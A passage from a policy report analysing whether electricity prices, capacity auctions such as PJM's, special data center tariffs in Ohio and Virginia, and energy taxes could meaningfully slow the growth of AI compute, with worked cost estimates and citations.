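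So it matters whether chips really are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the spring of 2026, compares trying to rent a large group of chips to trying to buy drugs. The evidence from the autumn is less clear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply in November. Soon afterward, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who described AI startups quietly trying to get rid of servers they had rented. The index firms saw a smaller change. Ornn's head of markets told reporters that rents for chips hired on demand had dipped once, when new rules restricted remote access to chips, and Сизов cites other firms that saw no effect on demand. The shortage seems to have eased for some sellers but not ended.

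If it did end, an electricity tax would become much more powerful. If rents fell by half, to $1.20, power would be 5.5 percent of the rent, and owners would switch chips off at $1.09 per kilowatt-hour. The tax needed for a 25 percent cut at an elasticity of -1 would drop to 36 cents. This is a drawback, because the tax would restrain AI companies most in a slump, when they were already slowing down, and least in a boom.

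### Paying more to start sooner

Newkirk and colleagues find that many AI companies should willingly pay several times the normal price for electricity, because cheap grid power takes too long to get.

"Pricing Water and Electricity to Govern the Growth of AI Compute" compares four ways of supplying a training site with electricity: an ordinary grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two off-grid systems of solar panels and batteries. Panels and batteries produce direct current, which chips use, while the grid and most buildings run on alternating current. One solar design converts the power to alternating current and back again, as is usual. The other uses direct current throughout, which avoids the converters and the energy they waste. It costs 18 percent less on average than the first, a saving of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

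A standard comparison would divide each design's lifetime cost by the electricity it delivers. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits:

Lost compute in year t = number of chips × idle hours in year t × $2.40

Adjusted cost per kWh = Σ [(capital + operating + lost compute in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [energy in year t ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

The sums cover the construction period and the decades of operation. The discount rate r is 7 percent, so a dollar lost during construction counts for more than a dollar spent on fuel ten years later. The half year in the exponent treats each year's costs as if they fell at midyear. In the model, solar sites take two years to build, gas plants take about four because turbine makers have long waiting lists, and grid connections take two and a half to five, depending on the region.

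For a site with 100,000 H100s in the Permian Basin of West Texas, solar power costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour with the direct-current design and 33 cents with the alternating-current version. Grid power generally has a lower unadjusted cost, and in Houston it costs 5.5 cents.

The standard case shows why the adjustment reverses this. If 100,000 chips sit idle for a year, their owner loses $2.1 billion in rent. Buying power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 6 costs about $200 million more each year. Starting a year earlier is therefore worth about ten years of the extra electricity cost.

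When the cost of lost compute is included, direct-current solar is the cheapest option in 85 percent of the locations that Newkirk and colleagues modeled across the continental United States. The grid is cheapest in the other 15 percent, including East Texas and Georgia, where power is cheap and the wait for a grid connection is about three years, and Maine, which has the country's shortest wait and some of its weakest sunlight. If a developer could finish a gas plant in three years, solar would be cheapest in 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

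The cost of solar power depends less on total sunshine than on the longest run of cloudy days, which the batteries have to cover. A site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the first and 61 cents at the second. In this model, raising the share of hours with full power from 90 to 99 percent saves computing worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and costs less than that in nearly every climate zone. Going beyond 99.9 percent is not worth the cost anywhere.

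These are modeled costs, and several assumptions favor solar. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay, and that manufacturers can supply direct-current equipment at a scale they have not yet reached. They size the batteries for a typical year's weather, which understates the cost of solar power by about 4.5 percent. They also leave out the cost of new substations and lines, which favors the grid. Their waiting times come from power plants that asked to join the grid, because they had no equally good record for data centers. The 85 percent is a share of locations, including many where nobody plans to build.

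The most doubtful assumption is the value of lost compute. The formula charges the full $2.40 for every hour of waiting, as though the company had already bought the chips and they sat unused. A sensible company would delay buying the chips or install them elsewhere. If half the rent covers hardware the company hasn't bought yet, waiting costs $1.20 per chip-hour. Newkirk and colleagues calculate the value of compute at which a company would be indifferent between solar and the grid, and the median across locations is $1.61. At $1.20, the grid would be the better choice in more than half of the locations. For a frontier laboratory, though, a year's delay may cost more than the lost rent, because a rival could release a better model in the meantime.

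Companies could also avoid a high tax on grid electricity by switching to off-grid solar. In West Texas, where grid power costs 6 cents, solar at 27 cents would be cheaper once the tax passed 21 cents, even for a company in no hurry. A 21-cent tax would add 23 cents to the cost of a chip-hour. At an elasticity of -1, and if chips were plentiful enough for companies to pass the tax on to customers, it would cut compute by about 9 percent, or seven weeks of growth. To get the full 25 percent cut, the government would also have to tax the electricity that companies generate for themselves.

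## What scarcity pricing did in electricity markets

Since July 2024, customers on the largest grid in the United States have faced a scarcity price caused in large part by data centers. The grid's operator, PJM, coordinates the power supply of about 67 million people in 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. The episode is the closest thing so far to a test of resource pricing for AI, though nobody designed it as one.

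### How an hourly price forms

Grid operators such as PJM run a continuous auction for electricity. Generators offer power at roughly what it costs them to run, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The last offer it needs sets the price for everyone. Suppose wind farms offer 300 megawatts at $0, gas plants offer 500 at $30 per megawatt-hour, and an old oil plant offers 200 at $150. If customers want 700 megawatts, the price is $30. If they want 900, the oil plant has to run and every generator, including the wind farms, receives $150.

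The oil plant earns only its fuel cost in those hours and nothing the rest of the year, so its owner never recovers the cost of building it. Economists call this the missing money problem. If too many of these plants close, the grid runs short on the hottest and coldest days.

Texas dealt with it by raising the hourly price when reserves ran low. The scarcity adder that it introduced in 2014 worked like this:

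Adder = probability of a shortage × (value of lost load − price of energy)

The value of lost load is an estimate of what customers would pay to avoid a blackout. Texas set it at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, which was also the legal ceiling on the price. If energy cost $100 and the chance of a shortage was one in ten, the state's pricing formula added $890. Once reserves fell below 2,000 megawatts, the formula set the chance of a shortage at 100 percent and the price rose to $9,000. Owners of H100 chips would save money by switching off at about $2,200, a price that would be reached when the chance of a shortage passed 24 percent.

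### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021, a winter storm froze gas wells and power plants across Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, cut off millions of homes to keep the grid from collapsing. ERCOT's pricing software counted the disconnected homes as lower demand, so the price fell to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour at one point, when it should have been at its $9,000 ceiling. The state's utility commission ordered ERCOT to charge the ceiling price, which stayed in place for more than three days, including over 30 hours after the blackouts had ended. The high price could do little to increase supply because frozen plants couldn't run regardless of price.

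Three days at $9,000 per megawatt-hour would cost the hypothetical 100-megawatt data center $65 million, well over its normal annual bill. If it bought at the hourly price, it would shut down instead.

All three Texas utility commissioners announced their resignations within a month. Their successors cut the price ceiling by nearly half, to $5,000, from the start of 2022, but raised the level of reserves at which the price reaches it. The legislature banned household contracts that passed on the wholesale price, and it let power companies borrow billions of dollars against the cost of the storm, which customers will repay over decades. Most of the charges stood. The state's market monitor asked the commission to cancel those from the hours after the blackouts, but the commission refused.

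### How PJM buys capacity

PJM relies mainly on paying suppliers separately for being available. It holds a capacity auction, normally three years ahead, for which it forecasts the year's highest demand and adds a reserve, currently 20 percent, so that it expects to run short on only one day in ten years. Power plants and customers willing to cut their use on request offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day. PJM credits each plant only with the output it expects in the riskiest hours. One price then applies to everybody, and the companies that sell power to homes and businesses pass it on.

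The amount of capacity PJM buys depends on the price. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by staff of New Jersey's utility regulator, describes PJM's sloping demand curve. PJM pays the maximum price if it can get only 99 percent of its requirement, half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and nothing at 106 percent. The requirement for the year starting in June 2028 is about 156,000 megawatts, so the difference between paying the maximum and paying half is about 3,900 megawatts of capacity. Four one-gigawatt data centers would add more than that to demand.

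The results below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Total, $ billion | Reserve target | Reserve bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | 10.9 | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| 2019/20 | $100.00 | 7.0 | 16.0% | 22.9% |
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | 7.0 | 15.5% | 23.9% |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | 9.3 | 14.7% | 22.0% |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | 3.9 | 14.9% | 21.1% |
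| 2023/24 | $34.13 | 2.2 | 14.9% | 21.6% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 2.2 | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 17.8% | 18.6% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 20.0% | 14.4% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 20.0% | 14.4% |

For years PJM had more capacity than it needed, and the price fell to $28.92. In the July 2024 auction, for 2025/26, the price was more than nine times as high. The next three auctions, in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, all ended at a price cap. According to PJM, the December auction was the first since the system began in 2007 to miss its requirement. The July 2026 auction missed by slightly more, 6,831 megawatts. With such a shortfall, PJM would have to run the grid with thinner reserves, though this does not mean that blackouts will follow.

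### Where the price cap came from

In December 2024, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power, alleging that PJM's July 2024 auction had produced unjust and unreasonable rates. PJM settled, and in April 2025 FERC approved a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for the next two auctions. The complaint thus led to a limit on future prices before customers began paying the July 2024 price in June.

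The cap was supposed to be temporary. After the second capped auction, Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that it had expired. PJM asked FERC in February 2026 to extend it for two more auctions, and FERC agreed in April, so the cap now covers every auction through 2029/30.

It is hard to measure how much the price cap hurt reliability. When PJM simulated the July 2026 auction without the cap, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois. Customers would have paid $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion and received only 77 more megawatts. But the simulation reuses the offers suppliers made under the cap, and PJM does not know what they would have offered without it. A higher price could also have brought more plants into later auctions.

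PJM calls its position a "credibility trap", according to Lahvis and colleagues. Investors need scarcity prices before they will build, but those prices hurt customers, politicians step in, and investors stop trusting the next high price. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy called this "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). Lahvis and colleagues are more sympathetic to the politicians. They argue that if permits and equipment shortages prevent anyone from building quickly, it is reasonable to object to customers paying billions for little extra supply.

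### Whether plants and demand responded

Very little new capacity has arrived. The July 2025 auction attracted nearly 2,700 megawatts of new plants and upgrades to old ones. The next auction attracted 774 megawatts, and the July 2026 auction attracted only 525, less than a tenth of the shortfall. Owners of coal plants offered about 3,500 megawatts less in July 2026 than in the previous auction, mostly because they planned to close the plants.

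Lahvis and colleagues blame delays that price alone cannot remove. Gas plants in PJM took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to grid connection agreement. Developers who order turbines now may wait five years or more before their plants run, and the cost of a new gas plant has risen from $1,100–$1,400 per kilowatt of capacity to perhaps $3,000. The auction also guarantees its price for only one year. The consultancy Brattle estimated that investors who expected high prices to be temporary would want between $633 and $3,040 per megawatt-day before building. New Jersey's regulators raised the problem of one-year prices in 2006, when they opposed the auction's design, and in 2011 the state legislature ordered utilities to sign 15-year contracts with new plants. Federal courts struck the program down for interfering with FERC's control of wholesale prices.

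There are some signs that supply is responding, but slowly. In April 2026, PJM reported that 811 projects totaling 220 gigawatts of capacity had applied in the first round of its reformed connection process. Many will never be built, and the rest will come online too late for the years in the table.

High prices did little to restrain data centers either. Between the last two auctions, PJM raised its forecast of peak demand by nearly 1,400 megawatts, mainly because of large new customers. Capacity from customers willing to cut their use fell from 7,299 to 7,017 megawatts, and nobody offered any under a program for customers who respond to hourly prices.

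This is what we would expect, because electricity is a small share of the cost of compute. For the 100-megawatt data center, the elevenfold increase in the capacity price since 2024/25 raises the annual capacity charge from about $1 million to $11 million, which adds about half a percent to the hourly cost of renting an H100. Without the cap, the charge would be about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, a thirtieth of the 73-cent tax needed to cut compute by a quarter when the elasticity of demand is -1. Raising the capacity price enough to match that tax would cost PJM's customers more than $900 billion a year, because households and factories pay it too.

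A data center can also reduce the charge cheaply by pausing when demand peaks. Utilities in PJM generally base a large customer's share on its use during a few peak hours of the previous summer. The $11 million equals about 50 hours of rent on a site full of H100s, so pausing for ten or twenty hours would save money if the operator could predict the peaks.

The forecast dropped sharply in the autumn of 2026. Analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts to cover its shortfall, down from 6,800, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The capacity price probably didn't cause the drop. Utilities may have just removed projects that were never going to happen. PJM had recently tightened its rules to count a large new customer as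 firm only after the customer makes a financial commitment and signs a contract or takes on a similar obligation.

The forecasts had been too low in some areas and too high in others. Lahvis and colleagues report that in the summer of 2025, demand from new large customers exceeded the forecast by 14 percent in northern Illinois and by 12 percent in Dominion's territory, which is mostly in Virginia. In three other areas, the large customers that utilities had forecast did not appear. Households pay for such errors because the auction buys enough capacity to meet the forecast, whether or not anyone uses it.

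### What caused the increase

PJM's independent market monitor, an outside company that checks the auctions for abuse, attributes much of the cost of recent auctions to data centers. It recalculated each auction without them and found that existing and forecast data center demand raised the total cost of the auction for 2025/26 by 174 percent while adding only 1.7 percent to the capacity bought. For 2026/27, the figures were 82 percent and 0.7 percent. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, attributed $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, or 46 percent, to data centers, btw.media reports. For the July 2026 auction alone, the amount was $6.3 billion, or 38 percent.

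The falling share does not mean that data centers are becoming less of a problem, because a cap now limits how far additional demand can push up the price. In 2025/26, before the cap, data centers accounted for about 64 percent of the cost. The monitor calculates that without the cap, they would have nearly quadrupled the cost of the 2027/28 auction.

SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose chip rental index appeared earlier, blames PJM for higher bills. Its analysts spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they call auction design and modeling the main cause of the increase. SemiAnalysis has some interest in the answer because it sells energy forecasts and tracks data center projects closely,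 but that is no reason to dismiss the criticism, since its analysts rebuilt the model to check it.

PJM changed its method for the July 2024 auction, when the price jumped. It started crediting plants according to how they perform when the grid is under most strain. Compared with the previous auction, generators offered 13 percent more generating capacity, partly because Dominion had rejoined the market, but received credit for 7 percent less. PJM reduced its requirement by a similar method, so the lower credit did not create a shortage by itself. In its reply to the monitor, PJM (2024) argued that the price would have reached the maximum throughout the region if it had adopted the monitor's earlier recommendations.

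The two explanations overlap. When supply is tight, removing 4,000 megawatts of data center demand would lower the price about as much as adding 4,000 megawatts of supply that the model had wrongly left out. Adding the monitor's $29.4 billion to SemiAnalysis's $12 billion would therefore count some of the same dollars twice. Data centers made supply tight, and the auction's design made a small shortage so expensive. PJM attributes to data centers about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of demand growth it expects between 2024 and 2030.

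Capacity is also only one part of a power bill. Wholesale costs in PJM rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, and both energy and capacity prices contributed. The monitor attributed only 9 percent of that total to data centers (Howland 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

In the Lawrence Berkeley study that Ostrovsky cites, states with growing demand tended to have lower average retail prices. This seems to contradict the monitor, but the study's data end in 2024, before customers began paying the high capacity prices. The IEA's explanation of the pattern depends on spare capacity, which PJM had until then. Once that capacity ran out, each new customer raised the price for all the others. The average can also mislead because large industrial customers pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, so a state's average price can fall when it adds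 data centers even if no household pays less.

### Who pays, and the backstop auction

Every customer pays the capacity price, and every generator that wins in the auction receives it, including plants that covered their construction costs long ago. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that only 7 percent of the $163 billion in capacity payments projected through 2033 would go to new supply. In New Jersey, average electricity bills rose 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because of the auctions. Households paid more because of data centers, most of the money went to the owners of existing plants, and the data centers kept growing.

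In January 2026, the White House's energy council and the governors of all 13 PJM states proposed that PJM make a separate purchase of new capacity, with guaranteed revenue for up to 15 years. Electricity suppliers would pay for it if they served data centers that had neither brought their own capacity nor agreed to accept power cuts in an emergency. PJM filed a plan for this "backstop" with FERC on July 31. Under the plan, PJM would help data centers' electricity suppliers sign contracts directly with new plants, then buy capacity itself to cover the rest of the 6,800-megawatt shortfall.

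The plan addresses both the short guarantee and the unfair distribution of costs, but only if the states cooperate. PJM would divide the cost among areas according to their expected growth in demand, and each state would have to assign its share to the new large customers. If a state did not, PJM might spread the cost across all the suppliers in the area, and households would pay again. Households could also be left with 15 years of payments for plants built to serve data centers that never opened.

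PJM had planned to accept auction offers from September 30, but on September 29 FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how it divided the costs. PJM postponed the auction, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). The Department of Energy also pressed PJM to make large new users pay for the supply they need. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives March 1, 2027, as the new target date. The amended plan changes how PJM divides the costs, the financial guarantees it requires from suppliers, and what suppliers owe if they leave.

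PJM's board had also wanted to leave new data centers out of the regular auction's demand curve from 2029/30 if they were not in the last forecast. They would stay out until new supply was available to serve them. In October FERC rejected most of a related plan to cut off such customers first in an emergency, partly because it intruded on state powers. In November the monitor and consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to delay the regular auction planned for December 2026 until the forecast changed. The auction was still going to include data center demand they thought should be left out, and they warned of a threat to reliability and billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

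Taking data centers out of the forecast would lower the price for everyone else. Data centers would also get the lower price unless they had to buy their own supply or accept being cut off. Without one of those conditions, the change would weaken the scarcity price just as demand from AI companies was making power scarce.

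## Special rates and taxes for data centers, and who sets them

The federal government regulates wholesale power, but state officials decide how to divide the cost between data centers and other customers. Several states now have separate rates for data centers, and Virginia taxes their electricity. Officials deliberately aimed these charges at the industry, unlike PJM's capacity price, but each is a small fraction of the 73 cents per kilowatt-hour that would cut compute by a quarter.

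### How a utility earns its profit

The company that owns the power lines in an area usually has a legal monopoly, so a state commission sets its prices. The commission starts with the total that the utility may collect in a year, called the revenue requirement:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the money the utility has invested in equipment, less the depreciation that customers have already paid. Customers reimburse the utility for fuel and wages at cost. The utility makes its profit on the rate base, so building more equipment increases its profit.

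The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) allows Dominion, the state's largest utility, to earn 9.8 percent a year on its shareholders' money, which makes up 52 percent of its capital. Dominion had asked for 10.4 percent, while the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, argued for 8.9 percent, less than the state's own consumer advocate recommended. A lower return reduces the total that customers pay, which benefits both data centers and households, but the two groups still disagree over how to divide that total.

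Suppose Dominion borrows at 5 percent and spends $200 million on lines and substations for the hypothetical 100-megawatt data center. In the first year, shareholders earn about $10 million and lenders about $5 million. If the equipment lasts 40 years, depreciation adds another $5 million. If the data center pays the whole $20 million a year, nobody else has to pay for the equipment. If it never opens, the commission will often let Dominion collect the $20 million from its other customers, including the shareholders' $10 million, provided the investment looked prudent at the time.

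### How one customer's costs reach the others

The commission next divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories. In principle, each class pays the costs it causes, but most equipment serves everyone, and experts disagree about how to split its cost. In *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School study, Martin and Peskoe (2025) trace several ways the cost of serving data centers ends up on household bills.

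In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of new power lines, citing the closure of old power plants and the growth of data centers, mainly in Virginia. It divided the cost among utilities across the region, half by their share of demand and half by a computer estimate of who would benefit. Maryland's utilities got about 10 percent of the bill, and state rules assign an average of 66 percent of such costs to households, so Maryland households owe roughly $330 million. PJM assumes that new lines improve the grid for everyone, which is partly true, but households did not create the need for these lines.

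The same thing can happen with a single site. In July 2024, Dominion applied to build a $23 million project for one large data center. The commission's staff thought the project would probably not be needed yet without that customer, but under the rules at the time, households would pay about half.

Charges for power lines often depend, as PJM's capacity charge does, on a large customer's use during a few peak hours. A data center that shuts down for those hours avoids part of the cost of lines it uses for the rest of the year, and other customers pay the difference. The shutdown still has some value to them, because it may let the utility build less for the next peak.

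### Ohio's minimum payments

AEP Ohio, which serves the cluster of data centers around Columbus, had stopped connecting new ones when it proposed a large-load tariff in May 2024. The tariff is a special schedule of rates and contract terms for very big customers. AEP Ohio originally wanted data centers to pay for 90 percent of their maximum demand for ten years, but the state's utility commission approved a different version in July 2025.

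AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new sites of 25 megawatts or more. A customer contracts for a certain capacity and pays for a minimum of about 85 percent of it, even if it uses less. Smaller sites get a slightly lower minimum. For a site with 100 megawatts under contract, the minimum is 82.5 megawatts if it never draws any power, and 85 if it has reached 100 in the past 11 months. The contract lasts eight years after a ramp-up period of up to four years. A customer can leave after the fifth of those eight years by paying three more years of minimum charges. It also has to put up collateral worth half its total minimum charges, unless it has a strong credit rating and a lot of cash. This is a much bigger obstacle for a startup than for a company like Microsoft.

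AEP Ohio had reported 30,000 megawatts of data center requests, about three times the peak demand of all its existing customers. When it asked for a study fee, it received payment for projects totaling 13,000 megawatts. Customers then signed contracts for only 5,642 megawatts, according to the Marietta Times article *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The company says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as intended.

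The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's supreme court, replies that the 30,000-megawatt figure was never a serious forecast. Both sides may be right, because a developer who asks several utilities for power at once will drop most of the requests as soon as they cost money, without building any less. The drop in requests therefore does little to show whether the tariff slowed the growth of compute. AEP Ohio signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff, so it still expects almost 18,000 megawatts of new demand by 2035. Across all its states, AEP's contracted new demand doubled to 56 gigawatts in the four months to February 2026, with most of the increase in Texas, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026).

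The association's complaint about forecasts is stronger. In slides for PJM, AEP (2025) counted 85 percent of the 13 gigawatts in paid studies, or 11.1 gigawatts, as future demand. Less than half of the 13 gigawatts ended up under contract, and PJM's customers pay for capacity to match the forecast.

A minimum payment protects the utility's other customers but is a poor way to slow computing. The utility pays to build the lines whether or not anyone uses them, so it makes sense to charge for the capacity a customer reserves. Faivre and Cen similarly distinguish a tax on the electricity a company uses from a tax on the capacity it reserves, and the capacity tax encourages steadier demand. But a data center that has to pay for 85 megawatts of lines saves nothing on them by cutting its use to 60 megawatts, so once it has signed, it has a reason to keep its chips busy.

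The tariff covers the delivery of electricity but not the electricity itself. AEP Ohio buys power at auction for customers who have not chosen a supplier, so a data center on this default rate could raise the price for everyone else on it. In August 2026 the commission ordered data centers to give notice before they increase their use. According to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026), AEP Ohio will then buy their power separately and charge them the full cost.

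### Virginia's rates and its electricity tax

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. From January 2027, Dominion's customers of 25 megawatts or more will be in a new rate class, GS-5. They will pay for at least 85 percent of the delivery capacity they contract for and 60 percent of the generation (WYDaily, 2025). The generation minimum exists because Dominion, unlike AEP Ohio, owns power plants. The contracts run for 14 years, and the class covers sites with a load factor (average use divided by peak use) of at least 75 percent (Inside Climate News, *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*).

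In July 2026, the commission went further and moved toward charging data centers directly for the lines that connect them to the grid, leaving the larger lines upstream for a later case. It also changed the formula for dividing Dominion's transmission costs to account for the growth of large customers and their minimum payments. For a typical household, the expected increase in the monthly transmission charge fell from $2.90 to $0.94, TechInformed reports. The reduction came from dividing the same cost differently, which shows how much a household's bill depends on the formula.

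The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centers 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use between July 2026 and July 2028. Faivre and Cen believe it is the first American tax tied directly to data center electricity. The tax covers both grid power and power that a company generates for itself, so a data center can't avoid it by installing turbines.

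This tax of $11 per megawatt-hour is close to the hypothetical $10 tax. It would cost the 100-megawatt data center $9.6 million a year and, at an elasticity of -1, would also delay the growth of compute by less than three days.

Its effect will also shrink as data centers grow, because the state may keep only $600 million a year. The state must refund the rest, less its administrative costs, to the data centers in proportion to what they paid. Data centers reach the limit when they use about 55 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year. If they used twice as much, they would still pay only about $600 million in total after refunds, or 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour.

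Revenue from the tax may reach the limit in the first year. Schmidt (2026), in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*, reports that the tax raised $91.4 million in the first four months of the fiscal year, including $66.5 million in October. If October's pace continued, the total by the end of June would be about $623 million. The opinion writer Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that Virginia could gain an interest in having more data centers built, since the revenue already helps reduce insurance costs for 200,000 residents.

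The tax was a compromise over a much larger subsidy, Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment, which lasts until 2035. Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed ending the exemption early, reportedly because that could harm the state's reputation with technology investors, and the dispute held up the budget. According to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*, lawmakers settled the dispute by keeping the exemption and taxing electricity instead.

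Virginia's sales tax exemption matters more to an AI company than its electricity tax, because chips cost much more than power. At the earlier estimate of about $59,000 for a B200, a 5 percent sales tax, slightly below Virginia's rate, would add $2,950. The electricity tax for the same chip comes to about $460 over two years, or $1,160 if the state renewed it for the chip's five-year life. Together, the two policies still make compute cheaper, and ending the exemption would have done more to slow AI companies than taxing their electricity.

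### A rate based on pollution

In *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (August 2024), Hebous and Vernon-Lin, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), proposed taxing data center electricity at 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to bring the industry's emissions into line with global climate goals, or at 5.2 cents to also cover the harm that air pollution does to people living nearby. The tax could raise as much as $18 billion a year worldwide. For the 100-megawatt data center, the lower rate would cost $28 million a year and add 3.5 cents to the $2.40 price of a chip-hour, which at an elasticity of -1 would delay the growth of compute by about eight days.

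These rates are based on an estimate of harm, as Pigou recommended, but the estimate does not include the danger of AI models. Hebous and Vernon-Lin set a higher rate for cryptocurrency mining, 4.7 cents, because data centers tend to be in places with cleaner electricity. They would prefer a broad carbon price, and would give credits to companies that sign contracts for zero-emission power. A frontier lab that bought enough clean power could then avoid much of the tax and train as large a model as before. Hebous and Vernon-Lin also warn that companies might move to places with lower standards, and note that most governments instead give data centers generous tax breaks.

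### The White House pledge

On March 4, 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, The Washington Times (2026) reported. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies will "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and pay for all the new grid equipment that serves their data centers. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity.

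The proclamation does not enforce these promises. President Trump declares the pledge national policy and records that seven companies accepted it, but names no penalty, deadline or inspector. Power Magazine also found no binding enforcement mechanism, and the law firm Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, describes the approach as industry self-commitment instead of new statutes.

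Any force the pledge has comes from the states. Once a commission approves a rate, a company must pay it like any other customer, and Ohio's regulators cited the pledge when they issued their August order. But in the Virginia case decided in July, Amazon opposed a mandatory rule that would assign grid costs directly to data centers. It wanted developers to have the right to pay for their own infrastructure in exchange for a faster connection, according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. Google supported voluntary payments. Neither position breaks the pledge, which is voluntary, but both would let the companies decide when to pay.

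A company that kept every promise in the "build your own power plant" pledge might still raise its neighbors' bills, because the pledge does not make clear whether the electricity a company buys must come from new plants. If a data center buys the output of an existing plant, other customers have to compete for what is left, and the market price rises. The energy market experts consulted for *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) did not expect the pledge to shield households. Voluntary help has been modest so far. *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) reports that five data center companies gave AEP $8.4 million for bill relief in Ohio, enough for about 21,000 people.

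### Secret contracts and lobbying

Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts, in which a utility agrees on a price with a single large customer. They found that commissions frequently approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Utilities ask to keep the terms confidential, and commissions usually agree, so outsiders can't calculate whether the price covers the cost. Few people contest the contracts, since a household that spent months doing so might save a few dollars. Kansas allows a rate below cost if regulators think it serves the state's interest, and Mississippi has taken away its regulators' power to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

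If the price is too low, the utility can ask to recover the shortfall in its next general rate case. Martin and Peskoe's best evidence that utilities do this on purpose is a lawsuit against Duke Energy that did not involve a data center. Duke offered a large customer a $325 million discount to keep it from switching to a cheaper supplier, and its internal documents described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The plan became public only because the rival supplier sued. The case shows that utilities have a motive and a method for shifting costs, but not how often they have done so for data centers.

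Utilities have also charged customers for lobbying. Federal auditors found that FirstEnergy, an Ohio-based utility, had mislabeled lobbying expenses tied to political corruption as ordinary costs, which put them into customers' rates. The state commission had missed this in its rate cases. The corruption scandal surrounded House Bill 6, an Ohio law that subsidized power plants, and its effects have lasted. In July 2026, the state's supreme court upheld a decision on a coal plant fee that challengers say let utilities overcharge customers by about $115 million (Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court upholds utility commission decision allowing coal plant bailout fee* (2026)).

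Technology companies try to influence rates more openly. In October 2024, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others filed an alternative to the Ohio tariff with the state commission (PUCO 2025). The state's consumer advocate said it would have shifted more costs onto households (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, *Data Centers in Ohio*, 2026), and the commission rejected it. The companies have repeatedly told regulators in several states that they might build elsewhere if rates were unfavorable.

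Ohio regulators resisted the technology companies, but AEP, which was on the winning side, also stood to gain. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) reports that AEP told investors the minimum payments were increasing its revenue. The manufacturers have an interest too, since they fear that utilities will single them out next.

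All of this lobbying was over charges that barely affect the cost of compute. The 73-cent tax would cost a data center about 66 times as much as Virginia's tax does, so owners would have far more reason to spend money on politicians. Utilities would join them, because a smaller data center industry would need fewer of the lines and plants on which utilities earn a return.

### Whether data centers lower other people's bills

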